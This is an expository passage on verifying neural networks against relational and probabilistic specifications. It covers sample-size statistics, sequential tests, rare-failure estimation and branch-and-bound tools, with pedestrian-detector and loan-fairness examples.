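Their networks had at most 50 neurons. Most queries finished within a minute, but the proof for COMPAS at a threshold of 0.999 took 2 hours and 51 minutes. At 0.99, Marabou found a counterexample in 26 seconds. A search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to rule out every pair.

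### One perturbation for many images

Some relational specifications cover several inputs that all undergo the same change. A faulty camera may distort every image in the same way, and an attacker may look for one pattern that causes errors on many images, called a universal adversarial perturbation. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents RACoon, a tool that calculates how many of k given images a network is certain to classify correctly when the same small change δ affects all of them.

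Checking each image alone gives an overly pessimistic result. Suppose the correct label's lead over its nearest rival is 0.05 + δ for one image and 0.05 − δ for another, where δ is the same number in both and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The network gets the first image wrong if δ is below −0.05 and the second if δ is above 0.05. Neither image is robust by itself, so a tool that checks them separately cannot guarantee even one correct answer. But the two leads always average 0.05, so at least one is positive, and no value of δ causes both errors.

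RACoon applies this argument to real networks. It first sets aside the images that an ordinary tool can prove robust. From the rest, it selects the few that are closest to being proved robust and calculates a linear lower bound on the lead for each. It then adjusts these bounds and the weights in the average together to maximise the guaranteed average. A standard optimisation program combines the results for all k images.

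An exact calculation would need a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU in every copy of the network. RACoon needs them only for the outputs, so 20 images with ten labels require about 200, however many neurons the network has.

Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with an earlier tool that connects the copies only at the input, using standard convolutional networks for small images. RACoon raised the guaranteed accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points for groups of 20 images of digits and by up to 22 points for groups of 10 CIFAR photographs. They state that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on larger data sets such as ImageNet.

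RACoon is sound but incomplete, and its first version did not split problems into cases. RABBit, a later tool, uses branch and bound for universal perturbations, splitting on single neurons. The two tools check different properties, so SABRE's developers could not compare them directly and instead built similar single-neuron methods for their tests.

### How much harder is a pair than a single run?

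In theory, a property of two runs is not much harder to verify than a property of one, because self-composition turns it into the same kind of problem with twice as many neurons. But verification can still take much longer. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons can square the number of cases.

Verification also gets harder as the input region grows. A local robustness proof covers a tiny region, in which most neurons keep the same sign. Over a large region, many neurons can take either sign, and each of them needs approximate bounds or a split. One test of SABRE used 45 problems and varied how many of the input numbers could change. When one eighth of them could change, an average of 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs had an undecided sign, and SABRE solved 41 problems. When all of them could change, 406 ReLUs were undecided and SABRE solved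 24 problems. The test did not include single-run properties on the same networks and regions, so its results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the second copy.

Boetius and Leue note that researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools available in 2017, but that others have since verified it for some networks. This may be possible because trained networks use far fewer combinations of ReLU cases than they could in theory.

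Relational verification is still far from handling networks for real cameras. The largest network in SABRE's tests has 9,518 neurons, while the image classifier ResNet-50 has 802,816 ReLUs in its first layer alone. An image from a car's camera may also contain almost 600 times as many numbers as a CIFAR image.

A developer can avoid the second copy by fixing one input in each pair. To check the snow rule on 1,000 photographs, for example, the developer runs the detector once on each clear photograph and records the answer. Only the amount of snow then varies, so the verifier needs just a range for that amount and one copy of the detector, joined to a snow program that the verifier can analyse. This is a much smaller problem, but the proof covers only those photographs and the snow that the program can draw. For other photographs, the developer can test pairs, which may reveal violations but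 cannot prove that there are none.

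## What does a probabilistic specification say?

A probabilistic specification limits how often a property may fail, so it can allow for the errors that every realistic pedestrian detector makes. Its general form is:

for x drawn from D, Pr[φ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

Here Pr means "the probability that", D is the input distribution, φ is a property that each input either has or lacks, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure. If ε = 0.01, a random input from D must have the property with probability at least 99%. In this section ε is always a probability and r is a distance, although robustness formulas often use ε for the distance.

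The property φ can concern a single run, as in "the detector's answer matches the label". It can also be relational, as in "the answer stays the same when a program adds light snow", or contain its own "for all", as in "the detector is locally robust at x".

### Who chooses D, φ and ε?

The detector from the discussion of test accuracy is right on 95.2% of images if nine in ten come from daytime, but on only 72.8% if nine in ten come from the night. If φ is "the answer is correct" and ε is 0.05, the detector passes on the first distribution and fails on the second, so a developer who is free to choose D can decide whether it passes.

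Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that D should reflect the system's operational profile, which records how often each condition occurs in use. Zhao also argues that failures of φ should correspond to failures of the whole system. On this view, people who know where the car will drive should choose D, and the engineers responsible for the vehicle should choose φ.

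Zhao points to safety standards for acceptable levels of risk, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and DO-178C for aircraft software. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe ε as an adjustable parameter that trades the strength of the property against the effort of checking it. That is reasonable in research on verification tools, but for a safety requirement, somebody should fix ε before the developer finds out which values are easy to prove.

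The number also needs a unit. If a detector processes ten images per second and fails on 1% of them, it fails once every ten seconds on average. As Zhao explains, engineers usually limit failures per unit of time for systems that run continuously, and failures per demand for systems that act only when called on, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. To convert a rate per image into either unit, they need to know whether the errors occur singly or in runs.

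### The order of the quantifiers

Many robustness requirements involve an image x and a perturbation δ, a small change to that image. Their meaning depends on whether δ is random or can be any permitted perturbation.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely perturbations. For one classifier, every image has exactly one perturbation that changes its label. For another, one image in 100 changes its label under every perturbation, and the other 99 never do. The table shows how often each classifier meets three conditions.

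| Condition | One failing perturbation for every image | All failures on 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| A random perturbation leaves the label of a random image unchanged | 99% | 99% |
| All 100 perturbations leave the label of a random image unchanged | 0% | 99% |
| At least 99 of the 100 perturbations leave the label of a random image unchanged | 100% | 99% |

As formulas, the conditions become these requirements:

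Pr over x and δ [f(x + δ) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

Pr over x [for all δ, f(x + δ) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

Pr over x [Pr over δ [f(x + δ) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.01, both classifiers satisfy the formula for random pairs, but the one with a failing perturbation for every image isn't locally robust anywhere. The last formula has a separate tolerance for the perturbations, α, which is 0.01 in the table.

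An average over pairs still limits how many images can fail often. If 1% of pairs fail, at most 10% of images can fail under ten or more of the 100 perturbations, because otherwise those images alone would push the failure rate above 1%.

Real image classifiers show a similar gap between random and worst-case perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*Robustness of classifiers*, 2016) noted that classifiers vulnerable to worst-case perturbations are relatively robust to random noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, 2025) measured the gap for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The table shows how often the label stayed the same, among images that the network classifies correctly.

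| Largest change to any input value | Uniform random noise | Noise trained to cause errors | Search for a failing perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

The search adjusts each image step by step to increase the loss. It can miss failures, so the true share of locally robust images may be lower than the figures in the last column. At 16/255, a stronger search left 0.00% of the labels intact. Almost every image therefore had a perturbation that changed its label, although uniform noise changed the label in fewer than 3% of trials.

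The column for trained noise comes from a proposal by Wang and colleagues for cases in which nobody knows the noise distribution. They say that researchers commonly assume normal or uniform noise, but only as an illustration, and that anyone assessing a real system is supposed to justify a distribution with evidence from the application, which is often infeasible. They therefore search a set of distributions for the one under which the label stays the same least often. They prove that this minimum lies between the worst-case figure and the figure for any single distribution in the set. If the set also contains distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the minimum equals the worst case.

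Their numbers only estimate this minimum. The 76.27% was measured with noise that could depend on both the image and its correct label. Noise that depended only on the label reduced the figure to 64.88%, although the more flexible kind should be able to do at least as much damage. The training evidently did not find the worst noise, so 76.27% is too high to be a lower limit.

### From random noise to worst-case loss

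The simplest notion of this kind fixes one image and randomises only the perturbation. Zhao defines the local probabilistic robustness at that image as the probability that the perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same definition. Averaging this probability over images drawn from D gives the probability that the prediction is unchanged for a random pair of image and perturbation.

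Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, keep the "for all" over perturbations and randomise only the image. Write d(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. They define:

adversarial frequency = Pr over x [d(x) ≤ r]

adversarial severity = the average of d(x) over inputs with d(x) ≤ r

Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs at which the network is not locally robust. It is 100% for the classifier with one failing perturbation per image, and 1% for the one whose failures all occur on the same images. A low severity is bad because very small changes are enough to alter the label.

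Suppose r is 20 brightness steps, as in Bastani and colleagues' experiments. One network might fail within this distance on 30% of images, typically at about 18 steps, and another on only 5% of images, but typically at about 2 steps. The second network has better frequency but worse severity. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure in most cases. Their "severity" does not measure the harm an error causes, so a label that changes after two steps counts as equally severe whether it is on a traffic cone or a child.

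Expected worst-case loss, which Seshia and colleagues include in their survey, replaces the yes-or-no question with the loss used in training:

E over (x, y) [max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

E is the average over labelled inputs drawn from D, and max is the highest loss over perturbations of an input. Suppose a network gives the correct label of an image a probability of 0.9 under 99 perturbations and 0.2 under one other. The logarithmic losses are then 0.11 and 1.61. The average loss over the 100 perturbations is about 0.12, but the image contributes 1.61 to the expected worst-case loss.

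In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a compromise that ignores the small share α of perturbations that cause the highest losses. With α = 1%, the image above contributes 0.11. Training against the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and they argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of this drop. In their tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained this way beat all the alternatives by six percentage points at withstanding 99% of perturbations. These formulas are training goals and become specifications once someone sets an upper limit on the loss.

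### Relational properties with a probability

Mangal and colleagues apply a probability to Lipschitz continuity:

for x and x′ drawn from D, Pr[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r] ≥ 1 − ε

This property covers the whole distribution, unlike local robustness, and tolerates failures on improbable pairs, unlike global robustness. It suits inputs with a few measurements better than photographs. Two photographs drawn independently from a car's camera will almost never be within a few brightness steps of each other, so the condition would select a tiny and unusual set of pairs, such as two frames from a parked car. A developer can avoid this by drawing one image from D and generating its partner with a known transformation, such as adding snow.

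Demographic parity is a fairness requirement that compares groups instead of pairs of people. For loan decisions and two groups, A and B, it reads:

Pr[f(x) = "approve", given that x is in A] = Pr[f(x) = "approve", given that x is in B]

In practice, a specification would allow a small difference. If a bank approves 60% of one group's applications and 54% of the other's, it meets a limit of ten percentage points but not one of five. Seshia and colleagues compare demographic parity with noninterference, since both require that a sensitive input not influence a certain output. But two decisions can prove a violation of individual fairness, while establishing the approval rates in a large population takes many.

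Equal approval rates also don't determine who is approved within each group. A bank that approved the most creditworthy half of group A and a random half of group B would satisfy demographic parity exactly. Whether a decision rule satisfies parity depends on D as well, because the same rule may produce equal rates among applicants in one city and unequal rates in another.

### Three ways to write down D

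All these formulas contain D, and a program can check them only if someone defines D. The simplest definition is a data set. If a developer treats 10,000 test images as the whole distribution, each has probability 1/10,000 and every other image has probability zero. The specification is then exact, and a program can check it by running the detector 10,000 times, but it doesn't cover any image outside the data set. Developers usually treat the data set as a sample from a larger distribution, which introduces sampling error and leaves the larger distribution undefined.

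A developer can also write D as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices with stated probabilities. Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, present a language for writing such programs about scenes. In plain words instead of Scenic's own notation, a program for testing a pedestrian detector might read:

```
time: noon with probability 0.7, 10 p.m. with probability 0.3
distance of pedestrian: 5 to 80 metres, all values equally likely
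clothing: dark with probability 0.6, light with probability 0.4
require: the pedestrian is in the camera's view
require with probability 0.9: the pedestrian is on the pavement
```

Each run of a Scenic program produces one scene, which a simulator turns into an image. Scenic supports both hard constraints, such as the rule about the camera's view, and soft constraints, such as the rule about the pavement. Fremont and Yue needed about 20 lines to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. They use such programs to train for rare events, test under different conditions and investigate failures. In a case study, training images generated with Scenic improved a car detector more than artificial images from the best existing methods did. The later version of the language, in *Scenic* (2020), also describes how cars and people behave over time.

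D's advantage over a data set is that people can read it and argue about it. A safety assessor who thinks 30% is too little night driving can change one number. As in any simulator, the scene description also provides the correct label.

However, the constraints can change the probabilities the developer wrote. In the program above, 20% of pedestrians are less than 20 metres away before the constraints are applied. If half of these are outside the camera's view and all other pedestrians are inside it, discarding the scenes with hidden pedestrians reduces the share to about 11%. The developer may not have intended to test the most dangerous distances so rarely. The program also leaves out anything the developer did not think of, and the images are only as realistic as the simulator can make them.

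A learned generative model avoids some of this work. It is a network trained on real images to turn random numbers into new, similar images. D is then the distribution of its output. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) builds on adversarial frequency and severity but measures distances in spaces other than pixel space.

Generated images can look more natural than simulated ones, and nobody has to list what the scenes contain. But the generator is a learned component without a complete specification. If it did not learn to generate wheelchairs, the detector's failures on people in wheelchairs do not count, and the omission is harder to notice than a missing line in a program. Even when a developer requests an image with a pedestrian, somebody may have to check that it contains one.

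### One language for accuracy, robustness and fairness

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and colleagues, called for probabilistic logics because many learning algorithms offer only probabilistic guarantees. Kawamoto's *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) developed one that can express accuracy, robustness and fairness. It extends epistemic logic, in which somebody knows a statement if it is true in every situation, or "possible world", that they cannot rule out. In Kawamoto's version, each possible world is a data set.

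Let h(x) mean that a person sees a pedestrian in image x, and ψ(x) that the classifier reports one. The requirement that the detector find at least 90% of pedestrians, a measure known as recall, then reads:

h(x) ⊃ P≥0.9 ψ(x)

The symbol ⊃ restricts the data set to the images that satisfy h, and P≥0.9 means "with a probability of at least 0.9". Kawamoto's example is a detector with a recall of 0.95 on sunny days and 0.8 on snowy days. The logic expresses each figure by first restricting the data set to that weather. A fairness formula compares the classifier's outputs for two groups in the data set.

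Robustness needs one more symbol. K_r means "in every data set that results from changing each input by at most r":

K_r (h(x) ⊃ P≥0.9 ψ(x))

The formula means that however the images are changed within distance r, the detector still reports a pedestrian in at least 90% of those in which a person sees one. The formula assigns no probability to the choice of the changed data set, so this choice can represent an attacker whose behaviour nobody can predict.

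The classifier with one failing perturbation per image shows how strict K_r is. If the classifier is correct on the unperturbed images and people still see the pedestrians in the perturbed ones, the attacker can pick the failing perturbation for each image and reduce recall to zero. The formula is therefore false, even though 99% of random pairs are fine.

Writing the properties in one language also makes missing ones easier to spot. Robustness in the formula above is recall with K_r in front, so Kawamoto puts K_r in front of other measures too. One result is a requirement on precision under perturbation, where precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real. As far as Kawamoto knew, nobody had formalised this requirement before. For an emergency brake, it limits ghost braking.

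The logic does not include a verification method. A program can check a formula without K_r on a finite data set in time proportional to the number of examples, but to check one with K_r it would have to consider far too many data sets. Kawamoto also concedes that some basic statements, such as "this image shows a panda", have no mathematical definition, so the meaning of h comes from a human judge.

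### Objections to average-case requirements

Any average, including test accuracy, can hide rare but serious failures. A detector that misses every person in a wheelchair can still find 99% of pedestrians if wheelchair users appear in only 0.5% of the images. The developer can set a separate requirement for each group or situation, as Kawamoto does by requiring recall above 0.9 in every listed condition. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to list and can recognise in the data.

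Another response is to limit the average harm in the worst cases, which is called conditional value at risk. Zhao mentions it as an alternative to averaging over perturbations, and it also works for images. Suppose 0.5% of images are errors on wheelchair users, each with a harm score of 10, and all other images score 0. The average over all images is 0.05, but the average over the worst 1% is 5. The developer doesn't have to name the group in advance, but somebody still has to assign the harm scores.

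Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them from D. If one perturbation in 100 changes the label, an attacker who can try them all will find it, and 100 random attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding. Mangal and colleagues accept this limit and offer their definition only for settings without an adversary. Where an attack is possible, the specification can apply "for all" to whatever the attacker controls and use probabilities for the rest. Adversarial frequency does this, since the image is random but the perturbation is the worst one available.

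The specification also doesn't cover inputs outside D. A detector that passes on a distribution without snow may fail on every snowy image. Classical proofs have the same limitation; the lift proof, for example, left out stuck door sensors. An engineer can list the assumptions about a lift, but a distribution represented only by a data set may contain assumptions that nobody has noticed. A probabilistic program makes more of them explicit, and a monitor in the car can reject some unfamiliar inputs, but conditions can still change after the test.

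The objection about labels is harder to answer. "99% accurate on D" is meaningful only if every image in D has a correct label, and for photographs, people supply the labels. The specification therefore relies on labelled data instead of a formula to define a pedestrian. This still makes the task easier, because people can judge one photograph at a time without stating a general rule.

Wrong labels also limit how strict an accuracy requirement can be. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is right about every image agrees with only 98% of the labels and fails a 99% target. To meet that target, a detector must reproduce at least half of the labelling mistakes.

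## How are probabilistic specifications verified, and how many samples does it take?

A developer can check a probabilistic specification by running the network on inputs drawn at random from the input distribution D and counting the failures. This method, called statistical verification, always leaves some chance of a wrong verdict. A verifier can instead calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure, but this requires a precise mathematical description of D and has so far worked only for fairly small networks.

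### A test with no failures

Suppose a pedestrian detector may fail on at most one image in 1,000, so ε = 0.001. The developer draws n images independently from D, and the detector is right about all of them. If its true failure probability p were greater than ε, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ < (1 − ε)ⁿ

The developer chooses n so that the right-hand side is at most δ, the acceptable chance of passing a detector that should fail. (In this section δ is always this chance, not a perturbation.) Solving for n gives:

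n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With δ = 0.05, the developer needs 2,995 images without a failure. To show that the detector fails on at most one image in a million, the developer needs about 3.0 million. At this δ, the required number of images is approximately 3/ε.

The specification requires the detector to be right with a probability of at least 99.9%, and the verdict has a confidence of 95%, which is 1 − δ. This confidence means that a detector that violates the specification passes the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% chance of meeting the specification. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 6,905 images instead of 2,995. Making the specification stricter increases the number more, since dividing ε by ten multiplies it by ten.

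The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, which is why *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses sampling. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also suits language models. The trials take a lot of work, however, because three million images need three million correct labels.

This test also rejects many good detectors. One that fails on one image in 10,000 fails at a tenth of the allowed rate, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 images. The developer can decide in advance to allow one failure, which requires about 4,740 images, or two, which requires about 6,290.

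### Estimating the failure rate

A developer who wants to know the failure rate, and not only whether it is below a limit, can use Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to independent trials whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the average outcome in n trials and p is the true average, then for any margin t:

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²). Estimating the true rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 samples.

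The developer knows this number before the test begins, and the outcomes can be graded, such as harm scores between 0 and 1, as well as yes or no. But the inequality doesn't account for failures being rare. To show by this method that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000, the developer would need about 1.5 million trials without a failure, 500 times as many as the calculation above requires.

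For yes-or-no outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. It contains every failure probability reasonably compatible with k, the observed number of failures. Its upper end is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is δ/2, and its lower end is the one at which the chance of k or more is δ/2. With three failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.088%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.39%.

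A detector that is right on 9,300 of 10,000 test images has an estimated accuracy of 93%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 92.5% to 93.5%. This result does not establish the 93% accuracy that the developers of the SMIRK emergency brake required, because the true accuracy could be slightly lower.

Checking group fairness requires estimating the approval rate of each group. To measure the difference between two rates to within two percentage points, a developer can estimate each rate to within one point and allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of missing by more than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 21,911 applicants from each group. If the observed rates are 60% and 54%, the true difference is between four and eight points at 95% confidence, so the bank meets a ten-point limit.

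### Stopping early

All these calculations hold only if the developer fixes the number of trials in advance. If a detector fails the 2,995-image test and the developer tries again with new images, a detector that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing the new test. After 14 attempts, a detector that fails on just over one image in 1,000 has about an even chance of having passed at least once. Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they look good also makes an undeserved pass more likely.

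Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows the developer to look after every trial. The developer names a failure rate p₀ that is good enough and a higher rate p₁ that is unacceptable. After n trials with k failures, the test calculates:

Λ = k · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Λ is the logarithm of how many times more likely this result is at p₁ than at p₀. Each failure raises it, and each success lowers it slightly. If the developer allows about a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict, they reject the detector when Λ reaches ln 19, or 2.94, and accept it when Λ falls to −2.94.

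With p₀ = 0.2% and p₁ = 1%, a detector that never fails passes after 366 images. Each failure adds 1.61 to Λ, which postpones acceptance by about 200 images, but the test rejects a detector that fails twice within the first 36 images. For a detector with a failure rate of 0.2%, the test needs fewer than 600 images on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 915. For a failure rate between 0.2% and 1%, either verdict is possible, and the test may take longer.

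A sequential test is preferable when each trial takes a lot of time or computation, as a long simulation does. A fixed number of trials is simpler when a computer can run them all at once. *PRoA* (2022) uses a sequential method to check whether transformations of an image change a network's answer too often. The method needs no sample size fixed in advance, but the paper notes that its steps are difficult to run in parallel.

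### What sampled pairs can show

A trial may run the network more than once. To test the snow rule, which requires that light snow not change the detector's answer, the developer draws a photograph from D and an amount of snow from a chosen distribution. The detector classifies the photograph with and without the snow, and the trial fails if the answers differ. If 2,995 independent pairs all agree, at 95% confidence at most one pair in 1,000 disagrees. Because a trial needs no label, running three million of them is realistic.

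This establishes a probabilistic relational specification. The universal version requires the answers to agree for every photograph and every permitted amount of snow. One disagreement refutes it, but random testing can't prove it, however many pairs agree. If disagreements have a probability of one in a billion, a million random pairs will all agree in 99.9% of tests. Only a proof, or a test of every possible pair in a finite set, can rule out such rare disagreements.

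A specification can also combine a probability with a "for all". Adversarial frequency, for example, is the share of images on which some small perturbation changes the network's label. Testing random perturbations cannot prove that no perturbation changes the label. The developer can instead draw images at random, run a sound verifier on each to check all small perturbations, and count a timeout as a failure. If the verifier proves local robustness on 940 of 1,000 images, then at 95% confidence the network is locally robust on at least 92.5% of images from D.

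### Finding rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. One alternative, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution chosen to make failures more likely, then weights each failure to correct for the change. A failure on input x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, where p(x) is the probability of x under D and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution.

Suppose that night images make up 1% of D and that a detector fails on 1% of them but never on daytime images, so it fails on one image in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 images from D would contain one failure on average. If the developer instead draws half of the sample from night images, the detector will fail on about 50 of those 5,000. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again one in 10,000 but much more precise.

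The method assumes that the developer can calculate the weights and that the new distribution includes every kind of failure. If it contains no daytime images, the estimate misses all daytime failures. If it contains few, a single daytime failure may have a large weight and greatly change the estimate.

Importance-sampling weights are a particular problem for images. If each of 3,072 input numbers multiplies the weight by only 1.01, the total weight is almost 2 × 10¹³. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues therefore rejected importance sampling in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) and adapted multilevel splitting instead.

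Multilevel splitting needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input is to a failure, with s(x) ≥ 0 meaning that the property fails. For a classifier, this can be the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the correct one. The method draws, say, 10,000 inputs from D and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy at random in many small steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the lowest score among the inputs it kept. It then keeps the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the inputs are failures. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so six stages at one tenth each give an estimate of one in a million.

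The number of network runs therefore grows with the number of stages. Each stage takes about ten million runs with the 1,000 steps per copy that Webb and colleagues used in their main test. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² takes 12 stages, or about 120 million runs, whereas plain sampling would find an average of one failure per trillion runs.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact verification tools had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight. A typical run took about three seconds with multilevel splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. They also tested multilevel splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters, and its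 estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two.

In theory, these estimates are correct on average if the score varies continuously and the random steps produce a perfect sample at each level. In practice, the copies remain somewhat similar to the inputs they came from, and the method may miss failures in a small region that the surviving copies never reach. Anyone can confirm a failure it finds by running the network on that input, but if it finds none, the result is only an estimate. Webb and colleagues also stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and they warn that an attacker may still find failures rarer than that.

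### Adding up safe and unsafe regions

A verifier can calculate bounds on the probability that a property holds, without sampling. It divides the input region into pieces and uses interval bounds, or tighter ones, to classify each piece as safe, unsafe or undecided. The property holds everywhere in a safe piece and nowhere in an unsafe one. The total probability of the safe pieces is therefore a lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces is an upper bound.

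Take a network with a single input x, for which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely:

s = max(0, x) − max(0, 3x − 1.2)

The property is s ≥ 0, which is true for x up to 0.6, so its probability is 0.6. The verifier does not know this and starts by halving the region. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term is at least 0 and the second at most 0.3, so interval bounds allow s to be as low as −0.3. The piece remains undecided even though the property holds throughout it. Further halving gives these results:

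| Width of each piece | Safe | Undecided | Unsafe | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1/8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1/16 | 0 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 to 0.6875 | 0.6875 to 1 | 0.5625 to 0.6875 |

Pieces of width 1/8 are enough to prove that the probability is at least 0.5, and pieces of width 1/16 are enough to disprove that it is at least 0.7. If the requirement were at least 0.6, the verifier would never finish, because the lower bound approaches 0.6 without reaching it.

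A different input distribution changes only the probabilities of the pieces, so the verifier does not need to analyse the network again. For example, if large values of x are more likely, so that a piece from a to b has probability b² − a², the same pieces of width 1/16 give bounds of 0.316 and 0.473.

### Splitting the inputs

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turns this idea into a tool called PV. It splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability first, since settling them improves the bounds most, and it processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can choose which input to split by picking the longest side of the box or by using quick interval calculations to estimate which split would improve the bounds most.

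PV can also combine several probabilities. For example, a common fairness rule requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of an advantaged group's. If PV has shown that the first rate is between 53% and 55% and the second between 58% and 62%, their ratio is at least 0.53/0.62, or about 0.85, which proves that the rule is satisfied even though neither rate is known exactly.

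Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound and that, with suitable bounding and splitting methods, it eventually reaches a verdict except in borderline cases like the requirement of exactly 0.6. PV must be able to calculate the probability of any box, which is possible for many common distributions but not for a folder of photographs treated as a sample from an unknown D. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle affect a result.

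In their tests on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool called SpaceScanner. PV also took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that another tool, FairSquare, could not solve in 15 minutes.

Splitting the inputs works badly for images. Halving the range of each of 3,072 input numbers once produces 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits. Even a tool that chooses its splits carefully often needs too many.

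### Splitting the neurons

The alternative is to split on the sign of a neuron's value before the ReLU. In the one-input example, 3x − 1.2 changes sign at x = 0.4. Below this point s equals x, and above it s equals 1.2 − 2x. Both expressions are exact, so a single split shows that the property holds up to x = 0.6 and gives the exact probability.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this to larger networks. After each split, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the output and on the neurons involved, then bounds the probability that a random input belongs to that case and satisfies the property. One version splits neurons layer by layer, so each split is exact. The other picks the neurons whose splits should tighten the bounds most, as long as the bounds on those neurons are not too loose.

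They compared BaB-prob with PV and with *PROVEN* (2018), which calculates linear bounds on the whole network once and does not split. The next table shows the share of problems that each tool settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the more successful of the two versions.

| Network | Inputs | *PROVEN* | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification (SafeNLP) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
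| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 87% | 27% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks have 16 and 32 channels per layer, respectively. Splitting the inputs is clearly better when there are five inputs, and splitting the neurons is better for images. But even BaB-prob solves only a third of the problems for a four-layer network that is tiny by current standards.

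The properties for digits and photographs are also modest. The tools had to decide whether the correct label scores higher than one other, randomly chosen label with at least 95% probability under slight random noise. A network can satisfy this property even if one of the remaining eight labels scores highest. The noise is applied to a single image, so a positive result covers about as little of D as a local robustness proof.

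In theory, BaB-prob produces bounds that are guaranteed to hold, but calculating the probability of each case exactly takes too long when there are many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. The reported verdicts are therefore statistical, with confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems that the tool settled.

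The word "confidence" can be misleading in this literature. *PROVEN* uses it for the probability in the specification, so a network certified with 99.99% confidence satisfies the property for at least 99.99% of the random perturbations. This does not mean that the verdict has a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

### Larger boxes near the boundary

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to decide where to cut a box, instead of halving it in the middle, which ignores where the property begins to fail. The tool runs the network on inputs from an undecided box and concentrates on those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. It fits a regression tree to these inputs, and the tree divides the box with a series of cuts. An ordinary verification method then classifies each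 resulting box. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unlucky sample widens the bounds but doesn't make them wrong.

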